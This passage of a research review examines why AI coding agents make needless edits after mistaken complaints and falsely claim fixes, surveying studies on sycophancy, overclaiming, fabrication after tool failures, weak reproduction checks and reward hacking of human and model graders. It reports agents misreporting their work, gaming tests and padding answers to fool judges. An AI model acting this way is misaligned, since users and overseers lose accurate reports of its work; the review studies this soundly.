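| 3.8 Flash | 80.0% | 50.0% | 55% | 70% |
| 4.0 Argon | 57.9% | 22.9% | 30% | 35% |

Needless edits fell to between 23% and 50% on four of the five models and rose on the fifth, 3.5 Flash-Lite, although Bui writes that they fell on every model. The agents with the record passed fewer tasks on three models. On 3.8 Flash they passed 14 of 20 tasks, up from 11, but that gain could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

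The timing of the record seems to matter. In a separate test, a user wrongly criticized 75 correct reports and calculations that the models had written. Standard agents spoiled 41 of them (54.7%). Agents that wrote the record before reading the criticism spoiled 9 (12.0%), and agents that wrote the same record afterward spoiled 34 (45.3%). Bui's explanation is that an agent that has already read the criticism writes a record that agrees with it.

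There is less evidence for code on whether it matters when the agent writes the record. On SWE-Together, 3.8 Flash made needless edits after 5 of 18 mistaken complaints when it wrote the record first and after 8 of 17 when it wrote the record later. On SWE-Interact, the same model edited after half of the complaints either way (7 of 14 and 4 of 8).

Repeated complaints can also end up in the agent's record. In one session, the agent had met all six of its goals and stood by its work after a vague complaint. But in its next record update, it wrote that the work needed revision and cited the complaint as evidence. After another complaint, it rewrote the module and no longer met five of the six goals. An agent in the loop would face this risk every round, because the user keeps telling it that its work is wrong.

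### Standing firm against real bug reports

An agent can avoid every needless edit by ignoring its user, so Bui also tested agents on true complaints. In one test of 17 tasks, 3.5 Flash received mostly valid bug reports while it was still building the software. When given a plain instruction to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence, it left the code unchanged after 6 of 11 valid reports (54.5%).

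Bui gives a range of 54% to 70% for "stand-firm rules", but the 70% (7 of 10) comes from an agent that reviewed its own work before replying and had no instruction to stand firm. The standard agent edited after all 14 valid reports and the agent with the record after all 11, but each passed only 6 of the 17 tasks.

In a larger experiment, a reviewer challenged one requirement of a finished change, and a hidden test determined whether the reviewer was right. Agents with the full record missed more real bugs than standard agents on all four models. On 3.8 Flash, the agent with the record left the code unchanged after 10 of 26 valid complaints, compared with 4 of 24 for the standard agent. On 3.5 Flash, the counts were 2 of 17 and 0 of 24. The record still raised the share of tasks passed on three of the four models, including an increase from 13.5% to 26.4% on 3.8 Flash.

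In coding tests where half the complaints were valid and half were mistaken, standard agents fixed the bug in 25 of 45 valid reports across four models. Agents that wrote a record every turn fixed 18 of 46, and agents that skipped the record when they were at least 90% sure of their work fixed 18 of 39. Bui emphasizes the results for 3.8 Flash, where agents that could skip the record fixed 17 of 23 and standard agents fixed 12 of 23.

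The same test also counted sessions in which a bug recurred, which comes close to measuring the loop. This happened in 13 of 80 standard sessions and in 3 of 80 sessions with either kind of record. These counts may include bugs that went away and came back as well as bugs that the agent never fixed. But the standard agents passed 35 of 80 tasks, compared with 22 for agents with the full record and 29 for agents with the cheaper one.

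### Needless edits when nobody has complained

Agents also edit correct code when the user has not objected, including when a bug report is out of date. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five correct pull requests, in 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 edited the code in 80% of runs and deleted the feature in the other 20%.

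When the same models worked from the findings of an external checker, which found no problems, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The empty list gave them nothing to fix, so this doesn't show that they had become better at resisting a request.

Jiang and colleagues had Codex and Claude Code *refactor* 60 clean programs, that is, restructure the code without changing what it does. A simulated developer asked for more refactoring on each of ten turns and never gave a target or a reason. Across five models, the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, although nearly all the measurable improvement came on the first turn.

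Opus 4.8 stopped soonest on the shorter programs, at turn 3.24 on average. It then gave in to further requests and changed an amount of code equal to 6.69 times the original. GPT-5.4 never stopped within ten turns on those programs, and it removed an average of 13 elements per program that it had added.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code in the same turn in which they wrote that no edit was needed. On a set of student programs, Opus 4.8 made edits in 71.7% of the turns where it wrote this. This figure is less reliable because a keyword search identified the replies. Across the whole study, 28% of the turns the search flagged contained edits. Some of these may be real contradictions, but in others the agent may have called one part of the code finished while changing another.

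The simulated developer kept asking for work, so an agent that edited the code was following instructions. This is partly true of Bui's study too, where the mistaken complaint about cookies ended with an instruction to redo the code. Bui had no control group that received the instruction without the criticism, so the needless edits may reflect obedience as much as an attempt to placate a dissatisfied user.

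### Giving in or lacking evidence

The rival explanation for the loop is that the agent cannot see the bug and has nothing better than the user's word. On this reading, an agent that reopens the case after "still broken" is reasoning well. Bui's appendix sets out how much a complaint should count, using Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds that the work is right after the complaint = odds before × P(complaint | work is right) / P(complaint | work is wrong)

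Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it has fixed a bug, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that the user would complain 95% of the time if the bug were still there and 10% of the time if it were gone, because of a cached page or a forgotten restart. A complaint multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.95, to about 0.95 to 1, so the agent should now be about 49% sure. Even a two-word complaint from someone who can see the symptom can therefore justify doubting careful work.

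That calculation justifies checking the work again, but not editing it without checking. Bui's test of the timing of the record is the best evidence that missing evidence isn't the only cause. Agents that wrote the record before the criticism had the same reports and rules as agents that wrote it afterward, but they had not yet read the objection. If the agents had only lacked evidence, the order should have made little difference. But the test involved reports, and the criticism was always wrong when the work was right.

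In a typical debugging session, the user's complaint is true and the agent cannot observe the symptom. The agent would change something whether it wanted to placate the user or was making its best guess at a fix, so the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

One of Bui's comparisons suggests that a general instruction to check can achieve little. Agents that had to rerun the relevant tests and commands before responding, and change only what the results showed was broken, fixed 16 of 42 valid bug reports, while standard agents fixed 25 of 45. The difference may be chance, but if it is real, a likely reason is that the available tests did not reproduce the reported bug.

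### Whether agents claim fixes to please the user

No published experiment seems to directly measure whether agents falsely claim a bug is fixed to please the user. Such an experiment would need a bug that the experimenter knows is still there and users who differ only in how much they want good news. Bui counted edits and test results but did not examine what the agents told the user about them.

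The closest experiment is in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), which gave Claude Code and Codex published papers with their original code and data. In some runs, the prompt also pushed the agents to confirm the published result. The paper reports evidence of sycophancy under such prompts. But the share of tasks on which Codex failed to run the analysis at all also fell from 17.8% to 0.5%, which suggests that the pressure made it more persistent. Closer agreement with a published result could therefore come from persistence as well as sycophancy.

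Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, found little flattery when the model was given the evidence. They gave a model summaries of statistical results and varied the instructions, collecting 480 responses. One instruction was to make the most persuasive positive case possible. A model acting as judge found that only five of the 480 responses presented a result as better than the data supported. When told to be brutally critical, however, the model wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 97% of responses.

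Its tone changed much more often than its factual claims. In a debugging session, the equivalent would be a cheerful message that accurately reports what the agent had tested.

In a study by Asher and colleagues, which Balani and Panda describe, two coding agents refused direct requests for statistically significant results and called them misconduct. When the prompt presented the same search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents looked for analyses that gave larger effects, so the user's wish influenced the work as well as the final report.

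In other experiments, agents falsely claim success without any sign of what the user hopes for. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and report how they had done so. Across twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those runs they falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they did not mention that the review was incomplete.

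This fits neither explanation well. The prompts stated no view for the agent to echo and applied no pressure, although someone who asks for a complete review presumably wants to hear that it is complete. The agents also had evidence, because their own records listed the files they had opened. A third possibility is that an agent writes its final message from a general impression of the job without checking those records.

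Evidence does help in other settings. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, after 10–25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt. Most of these fabrications followed failures that the tool's output didn't mention. Agents that were notified of a failure reported it honestly. Similarly, in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent carried out tasks in business software. It got clear errors for bad code but almost no signal when it broke a business rule, and it almost always reported success.

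*Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also examined agents' reports after tool failures. False claims of success were close to zero when prompts expressed urgency or an expected answer, but reached 85% when prompts forced a choice. This is evidence against explaining the false claims simply as attempts to please the user. But the tasks also differed between prompts, so the wording may not have caused the gap.

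Agents may also make fewer false claims of success when users can check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analysed simulated customer service conversations. In areas where only the agent could act on the system, false claims of success made up 44–52% of all failures. In the one area where the simulated user could also check the system's state, such claims made up 3%. A person who reports a bug can usually check the result too, but only after the agent has claimed that the bug is fixed.

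Together, these results suggest that agents falsely claim a fix more often because they lack evidence than because they are trying to please the user, and the second cause is less certain. The main reason for doubt is the study of overclaiming, in which agents had the evidence and still misreported.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could collect sessions in which an agent tried and failed to fix a bug, and stop each one just before the agent writes its reply. Some copies of each session would include test output showing that the bug still occurs, and the others would not. In half of each group, the user would have asked neutrally for a fix, and in the other half, the user would have written that a customer demonstration that evening depended on it. Every claim of a fix would be false, so the researcher would only have to count them.

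| Condition | If the agent lacks evidence | If the agent wants to please |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user, no test output | Many false claims | Some false claims |
| Eager user, no test output | About as many | More |
| Neutral user, output shows the bug | Almost none | Few |
| Eager user, output shows the bug | Almost none | More than with the neutral user |

The last row is the most informative because the failed test is in the conversation, so missing evidence cannot explain a false claim. If false claims were equally common with both users even then, neither explanation would fit, and careless reporting would be a more likely cause.

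To distinguish a rate of 40% from one of 50%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the experiment would need about 385 sessions in each condition. Bui's tests with mistaken complaints had 20 to 40.

Bui's record also has a version that takes fewer resources. Before the user replies, the researcher privately asks the agent how likely it is that its work is correct and complete. The researcher could then compare that number with what the agent has just told the user. An agent that announces a fix while privately giving it a 40% chance of being correct and complete is claiming more than it believes, at least by its own estimate. These estimates are rough, since Bui found that models judge a single requirement much better than a whole change, so the question should be about the reported bug alone.

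## Experiments on reproducing the bug before claiming a fix

An agent that can't reproduce a bug has no direct evidence that a change fixed it. If this is the main cause of false fix claims, agents should make fewer of them when they can run code that reproduces the bug. Several experiments test parts of this prediction.

### Why a check has to fail first

Suppose a user reports that an online shop rejects a valid coupon at checkout. The agent changes the code that calculates discounts, writes a test that applies the coupon in the shopping cart, and sees the test pass. If the cart always accepted the coupon, the test would have passed before the change too, so passing doesn't show that checkout is fixed. The agent would have discovered this by running the test on the old code.

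Researchers sort tests by their results before and after a change:

| Before | After | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The change removed whatever made the test fail |
| Fails | Fails | The bug is still there, or the test is faulty |
| Passes | Passes | The behavior that the test covers still works |
| Passes | Fails | The change caused a regression, or the test expects outdated behavior |

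*SWE-Tester* (2026) formally defines when a set of tests reproduces a reported bug. At least one test must fail on the buggy code R and pass on R ∘ X\*, the same code with the developers' actual fix X\* applied, and no test may fail on R ∘ X\*.

An agent in a live session doesn't have X\*, so it can only check that a test fails on the old code and passes after its own change. Agentless, an automated repair system, keeps a test script only if the script fails on the unrepaired code. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such a failure doesn't show that the script fails for the reported reason. A script with a misspelled file name also fails, and it starts passing once the agent corrects the name.

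### How much agents' own tests reveal

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* shows how often agents miss mistakes they have tried to check for. The researchers built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 Python projects and gave them to ten agents. After each request, they ran tests based on the developers' own, without showing the agent the tests or the results. The next request started from the code the agent had left.

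The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but 8.6% of all submissions failed the hidden tests for the request. Among submissions that followed a passing test run, 8.3% failed, so a passing run was almost no evidence that the work was right. A passing run preceded 59% of the failures.

One agent, running GPT-5.6, was asked to make a program's three decorators (markers that attach extra behavior to a function) work together on one function. Each already worked alone after an earlier request. The agent tested the combination, saw all 41 application tests pass and submitted the change, but two of the decorators no longer worked alone.

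A test can also go from failing to passing because the agent broke something. In another project, an early request specified that a block's name should appear without a colon, but two older tests still expected the colon. While working on a later request about lists, Claude Fable 5 noticed that these tests failed. It confirmed that they had also failed before its change, added the colon and reported that all 87 tests passed. The program then no longer did what the early request had specified.

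Missing evidence doesn't account for every false report. In at least 43 (14%) of a sample of 300 failed submissions, the agent's own test output named a test that later failed in the hidden check, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

Asking another agent to check the work wouldn't have helped much. When the ten models judged finished code, they were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

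The agents completed 95% of the requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the 20-request chains. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because an agent that succeeds on each request 95% of the time would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Chains can do better than that because agents sometimes repair earlier mistakes, and a chain counts as complete if the final code passes. Starting from broken code does make failure more likely, though. For three models, the next request failed 22–29% of the time after an unnoticed mistake, compared with 6–14% when the same request started from the developers' own code.

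### What a bare "verification failed" achieves

The researchers then told the agents when a submission had failed, saying only that the code did not satisfy the previous request and that the agent should fix it. When agents got one such message and one chance to repair the code after each failed request, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Gains for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 points, and three of the ten were too uncertain to distinguish from no gain. The share of chains with a regression at some point also rose, by 3 to 9 points, because the agent had to fix code without any memory of writing it.

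For two models, the researchers repeated the message after every failed repair, up to eight times. This closely resembles a user who writes "still broken" after each failed fix.

| Messages sent | Failures repaired by GPT-5.6 | Failures repaired by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 47.6% | 52.6% |
| 8 | 53.9% | 58.7% |

If each submission counts as a claim that the bug is fixed, about 70% of these failures led to repeated false claims, because the agent resubmitted broken work after the first objection. More than 40% remained unfixed after eight objections. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of the failures in the first round, but only about 6% of the remaining ones in the fourth and 2% in the eighth. The repair rate fell partly because the remaining problems were harder.

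Naming the failing tests in a single message raised the share of failures repaired to 46% for GPT-5.6 and 47% for Kimi K3, about the same as three messages without the names. The agents still couldn't run the tests, so they had a better description of the failure but no reproduction. These requests were for new behavior, and agents might do better or worse at repairing a reported bug.

In a separate trial with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the researchers also sent the message when the code was already correct. The agents resubmitted it unchanged only about 1% of the time. In 97–98% of cases, they edited the code and it still passed, and in the remaining 1–2% they broke it. The edits don't show whether the agents believed the complaint, because they had no failing case to compare with it and were told to fix the code.

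### Whether agents look for the bug before editing

A bug report can be wrong or out of date, and an agent that reproduces the bug first should notice. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* with FixedBench, 200 tasks in which the code already contained the developers' fix. The agent received the original bug report and should have left the program's code alone, though it could add tests and documentation. Across five models in four coding products, agents made unnecessary code changes in 35–65% of cases.

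The researchers tried different instructions on two models. The table shows how often the agent correctly left the code unchanged.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve this report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; fix it only if it is still there | 80.5% | 88.5% |

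Telling the agent to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instructions also allowed it to stop. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label Sonnet 4.6's actions in each run. With either instruction to reproduce the bug, Sonnet recognized in about 80% of runs that the bug was already gone. But when the instructions didn't mention stopping, it often edited the code anyway. Even without special instructions, it recognized that the bug was gone in about a quarter of the runs in which it made unnecessary edits.

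Agents may therefore need more than better evidence. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the agents take a bug report to imply that success requires a code change. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason made no significant difference.

The instruction that worked best, to fix the bug only if it was still there, did harm when the bug was only partly fixed. The researchers took 150 tasks in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had tried and failed to repair the code, and left its failed patches in place. This resembled a project after a first false fix claim, except that the agent received only the original bug report and wasn't told the patch had failed. With the report alone, Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged 71% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 77%. Adding the instruction raised these figures to 81% and 94%.

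The failed patch also made successful repairs much rarer. Given only the bug report, Sonnet fixed 8.7% of the bugs, compared with 27.3% of the same bugs when the code contained no earlier patch. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rates were 5.3% and 24.4%. This is likely because the patch handled the example in the report, so the agent's reproduction passed while other cases still failed. A user who starts a new session and pastes in the original bug report could have the same problem. Adding "the last change did not fix this" would make clear that the bug remains, though the experiment didn't test that.

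### What a good bug report contains

Human developers face the same difficulty with bug reports from strangers. In a 2008 study by Bettenburg and colleagues, open-source developers considered steps to reproduce, stack traces (lists of the functions running when a program failed) and test cases the most important parts of a bug report. According to *Enhancing Mobile App Bug Reporting via Real-time Understanding of Reproduction Steps* (2022), these were also the hardest for reporters to provide. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) ranks observed behavior, screenshots and expected behavior next in importance, in that order.

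Someone who has never seen the problem could follow usable reproduction steps and get the same result. If a user reports only that "the export is still broken," the steps would need to add the browser and account, the records to select, the button to press, the file the user expected and the file that appeared.

Many bug reports don't include steps to reproduce the bug. *Enhancing Bug Reports for Mobile Apps* (2018) cites a study of open-source Android apps in which only about 46% did. Even when users give steps, they may leave some out or word them vaguely. In *Toward Interactive Bug Reporting for (Android App) End-Users* (2022), one reporter wrote "Add comment", which covers several taps on unnamed parts of the screen. The study collected 108 reports of 12 known bugs, half through a tool that guided users through the steps and half through a system called ITRAC. Reports from the guided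 tool had fewer missing and incorrect steps. Novices gave about five times as many incorrect steps through ITRAC as through the guided tool.

Agents may need somewhat different information from a bug report than human developers do. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026), researchers gave 441 bug reports to an agent running three different models. Longer reports did not simply lead to better results. The agent seemed to benefit most from information that pointed to a plausible repair. These are associations, and bugs that people can describe in such detail may also be easier to fix.

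In a controlled comparison, *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a precise bug description helps agents. It took 200 real bugs, each from a different web application, and gave agents the running program, its code and a browser. The normal request named only an area to examine, such as board sharing in the project-management tool Focalboard. A more detailed version described the bug and the expected behavior. Five agents fixed 35.0–51.5% of the bugs with the normal request and 96.0–96.5% with the detailed one.

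The rest of the experiment shows where the agents got stuck without a description. On average, the 14 agents reached the feature with the bug in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behavior in only 50.0%. They found the cause in 43.8% and restored the correct behavior in 41.0%. Once an agent had found the cause, it fixed the bug about 94% of the time.

An agent can reach a bug's symptom without recognizing it as a bug. In the Focalboard case, a user shares a board with a colleague, but the board never appears in the colleague's sidebar. Reproducing this takes nine steps and two accounts. The four agents the researchers inspected all reached the empty sidebar, but only two treated it as a bug. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other problems, and Claude Opus 5 decided that the behavior was intentional because the existing tests didn't require the sidebar to change.

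The 96% figure doesn't mean that a user who gives reproduction steps can expect a fix 96% of the time. The detailed request for Focalboard specified that sharing should put the board in the member's default sidebar category, which comes close to stating the cause. A user would ordinarily report only that the colleague can't see the board. Yao and colleagues also chose bugs that they could reproduce by hand and that any user would recognize. The result does show that current agents can usually repair such bugs when they know what is wrong and can run the program.

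The agents rarely used the browser unless told to. Without the instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened it in 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 in 6. With it, both used the browser in every task, and the success rate rose from 39.5% to 42.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 31.5% to 43.5% for GLM 5.3. An agent with a working browser may therefore still claim a visual fix without looking at the page.

### When the reproduction passes and the bug remains

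A reproduction usually covers one way of triggering a bug, so an agent can make that case pass and leave the others broken. Security bugs provide a clear test of this, because their reports often include a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), a paper by Northwestern University researchers, tested coding agents on 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, the researchers checked whether each patch stopped the crash, then ran the tests that the project's maintainers had written for the real fix. The newest of three generations of Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time, so about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed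 those tests.

One patch for a bug in PHP corrected the logic the same way the maintainers had. Another stopped the crash by raising an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which also broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches passed PHP's existing tests. An agent that had reproduced the crash and seen it disappear could reasonably have claimed that either patch fixed the bug.

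The maintainers' tests can also be too strict. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark counted it as a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the 61% may be somewhat low. On the other hand, an agent can pass by copying an earlier answer. In a version of the experiment that included the project's full history, an agent found an earlier fix for a related bug and followed it almost line by line. For a real user, that would be a sensible way to repair a bug that has come back.

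*PatchBench* (2026) describes similar failures on 213 security tasks, of which the best of 11 agents solved 59%. Some patches blocked the path in the crash report, but other inputs could still reach the same flaw. Others deleted the operation that crashed, along with a feature that depended on it, or rejected valid inputs. For an ordinary bug, the equivalent would be removing the button that triggers an error message.

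To catch such patches, an agent needs at least one more failing case that triggers the same fault in a different way, and some cases that already worked and should still work. In the coupon example, it could try a coupon for a different product and an expired coupon, which should still be rejected.

Agents can write some of these tests themselves, but the benefit varies. *ReProAgent* (2026) notes that bug reports on platforms such as GitHub rarely include a runnable test, so several systems now try to generate one from the report. *REAgent* (2026) found that many generated tests were imperfect but still improved repairs. *SWE-Doctor* (2026), however, found little or no gain from using generated tests directly to guide a repair. Tests that would still fail after the real fix misled the agent, and correct ones often covered only one form of the bug.

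SWE-Doctor runs several reproduction tests that approach the bug in different ways and uses what happens during the runs to diagnose the cause. On SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult bugs from real projects, its solve rate was 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points higher than those of the agents it was compared with. The gain suggests that reproducing a bug is more useful for diagnosing the cause than as a test for the fix to pass.

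### Dan Abramov's scroll bug

*How to Fix Any Bug* (Abramov, 2025), a developer's account, shows how a user can turn a symptom that only a person can see into something an agent can measure. The bug was in a web app that shows a series of cards, each with a button that scrolls to the next one. When Abramov made the button also contact the server, the scrolling jittered and broke.

Abramov asked Claude to fix scrolling that jittered every time he clicked a button. Claude rewrote the conditions that controlled the scrolling and said the bug was fixed, but it wasn't. It then switched from smooth to instant scrolling and tried several other changes, each time claiming success. Abramov blames these false claims on Claude's lack of a reproduction. He could reliably reproduce the jitter himself by clicking the button, but Claude couldn't see it, and a few screenshots wouldn't have captured it.

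Abramov replaced his reproduction with one that Claude could run. Claude would measure the page's scroll position before and after clicking the button. If scrolling worked, the two numbers would differ. Claude added logging, opened the page in a browser it could control and found that the position didn't change. Claude could now detect a form of the bug without Abramov's help.

The new check could still have misled them by failing a correct repair. If Claude had taken the second measurement before the page had time to move, the numbers would have matched even though the bug was fixed, and Claude would have discarded the repair.

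To test this, Abramov had Claude temporarily disable the call to the server, a change he already knew would restore the scrolling. The two numbers then differed. He recommends switching such a change on and off several times to see whether the result follows it each time, and also making some unrelated edits, because something that happens to alternate with every edit could produce the same pattern.

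The measurement showed the page's failure to scroll rather than the jitter itself, and the two might have been separate problems. Abramov accepted that risk because the failure to scroll also depended on the server call and was worth fixing anyway.

He then asked Claude to reduce the program while keeping the bug:

1. Run the check and confirm that the bug is there.
2. Remove something from the relevant code.
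3. Run the check again.
4. If the bug is still there, save the smaller version.
5. If the bug is gone, write down a possible reason, go back to the last saved version and remove something smaller.

Each saved version still has the bug and is smaller than the one before. Eventually there is so little left that the cause is easy to find. A small example built from a theory, however, may leave out whatever causes the bug.

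Claude built three small examples anyway, based on its theories about the cause, and all of them worked correctly. It reported that it had ruled out everything it could think of and couldn't explain why the real page failed. Abramov told it again to only remove things, and Claude narrowed the problem down to a single file.

The scrolling worked when Abramov moved that file out of the app's shared page layout and broke again when he moved it back. The layout contained a component from the React Router library that restores a page's previous scroll position. It was supposed to run when the user went to a different page, but a bug in the library made it run whenever the page's data refreshed. The server call triggered a refresh, which interrupted the scrolling. React Router's developers had already fixed the bug, but Claude had set up the project with an older version of the library.

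This was one bug and one developer, with no comparison run, but the agent's reports changed after it could measure the problem. Before that, it repeatedly claimed success. Afterward, it said it couldn't determine the cause, but it could show that a workaround, delaying the server call, restored the scrolling. The reproduction let it tell whether a change worked, but a person had to find the cause.

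### How much a missing reproduction explains

An agent can make the same false claim several times without noticing because it has not reproduced the bug. Abramov's case shows this, and the repeated "verification failed" messages show how long the pattern can last when the agent is told only that it was wrong.

The lack of a reproduction doesn't fully explain why repairs fail. In Ye and colleagues' experiment on retrying failed repairs, the agent could run the tests that exposed the bug, but most retries still failed. Other agents ignored failing tests in their own output, or edited code after recognizing that the bug was gone. A reproduction prevents false claims only if the agent runs it after the last edit and reports the result.

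None of these experiments compares how often agents falsely claim a fix when given a runnable reproduction and when given only a user's complaint, so the size of the effect is unknown. The evidence best supports the view that a missing reproduction is a major cause of false claims when the agent can't observe the bug, and a minor one when the bug already makes a test fail.

Agents often can't observe visual bugs, which arise in frontend work, where pushback is especially common. Some visual bugs can be measured numerically, as Abramov's was. For example, an agent can measure whether a button lies outside the window or whether one label covers another. A sluggish animation is harder to check for, because the user may not be able to say what speed would be right.

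Timing bugs are difficult even when the agent can see them, because an intermittent bug can stay hidden through several runs. For the same reason, one clean run after a deletion in Abramov's reduction doesn't show whether that deletion removed the cause. Adding logging can also change the timing enough to hide the bug.

When a bug depends on the environment, the user can sometimes copy the relevant conditions to a place where the agent can work, such as a test database containing the one record that triggers the bug. Otherwise, someone with access to the original environment has to run the steps and return the result, as in Cursor's Debug Mode.

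## Explanations from training, and whether the claims are lies

Some agents report success even when their own records show failure, so failure to reproduce the bug can't explain every false fix claim. Many researchers suspect the way developers train the models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually continue with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more common. The grader may be a person, a model that imitates people's ratings, a language model with a checklist, or a set of tests.

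### The argument from rewards

The argument that this training produces confident fix claims has four premises:

1. Graders give higher scores to work that looks finished.
2. Saying that a bug is fixed costs less than checking.
3. Graders often don't compare what the agent says with the record of what it did, so unsupported claims score well too.
4. The habit carries over from training to sessions with users.

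A small calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose an attempted fix works with probability p, and the grader gives one point for a fix that it accepts. An agent that claims success without checking gets nothing if the grader catches a false claim, which happens with probability q. An agent that checks first pays a cost c in time or computation. If the check shows that the fix failed, the agent admits it and gets r points for honesty. The expected scores are:

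- claiming without checking: 1 − q(1 − p)
- checking and reporting truthfully: p + r(1 − p) − c

Claiming without checking scores higher whenever q + r < 1 + c/(1 − p). With p = 0.6, c = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the grader would have to catch more than 92.5% of false claims for checking to score higher.

If the grader gives no credit for honesty, then r = 0 and checking is never worthwhile, even if the grader catches every false claim. Hidden tests, for example, may detect every failed repair, but they score it zero whether the agent says "I fixed it" or "I couldn't fix it".

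The calculation leaves out a large benefit of checking, since an agent that sees a failure can try again. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares coding agents on 416 tasks that some solved and others did not. On 63% of the tasks, the successful runs took more steps than the failed ones. Training on test results can therefore encourage an agent to work longer without rewarding it for an accurate final message.

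### People as graders

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make bad work more convincing. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or on an automatic imitation of them. In one experiment, they trained a small model to write programs. People in a pilot study had judged programs by writing 2.4 simple tests each on average, so the researchers rewarded the model when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

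Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs the model wrote after training, although the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students mistakenly accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones.

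The trained model's programs were harder to read and better at passing the kind of test a student would write. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's version passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's version passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

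The experiment supports the premise that shallow checks reward work that looks right, but it doesn't show a model learning to make false claims, because the programs came with no statement that they worked.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the setup. In the programming experiment, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read.

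The question-answering experiment had a bigger flaw, because in 86–88% of cases the shortened story given to the model didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of this experiment with the full story and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the programming experiment or the human evaluations, so the students' results have not been disproved but now have another plausible explanation. The researchers accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

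Someone who has reported a bug can check a claimed fix by repeating the steps that caused the bug, but a rater reading the agent's final message cannot. Ratings collected before this check could reward false fix claims, while ratings collected afterward would penalize them.

### Language models as graders

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested how well language models can tell false successes from real ones in agents' transcripts. It used five judges and five prompting strategies, and gave some judges the full task specification. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

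No combination scored above 0.65 on customer service conversations, and the judges reached only 0.54 on records of agents' requests to other programs. The judges relied on confident closing language in the conversations and on the amount of activity in the records. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on the conversations and 0.95 on the records, so the transcripts contained signs that the judges missed.

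Two other studies found models exploiting this weakness during training. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored written answers against a checklist. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed that its answers met the checklist even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation, and the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the suspect answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each item of content, and removed credit if the quotation was missing or only a heading.

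*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates what an agent's tools would return. According to Yang and colleagues, the model learned to add assurances of success to the simulated results, which raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate. In response, the developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge's preferences could not affect.

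Neither model was a coding agent reporting to a user, and some models used as judges rarely favor empty boasts. Yang and colleagues cite tests by Zheng and colleagues in which a version of GPT-4 preferred a fixed, persuasive text with no information about the task in less than 1% of comparisons. An assurance attached to plausible work may be more effective.

### From graders to coding agents

Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 explanation from OpenAI that o3, a reasoning model, made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained the model, so the explanation carries some weight. Testing it would require training two copies of a model, with the only difference being whether the grader compared claims with the record.

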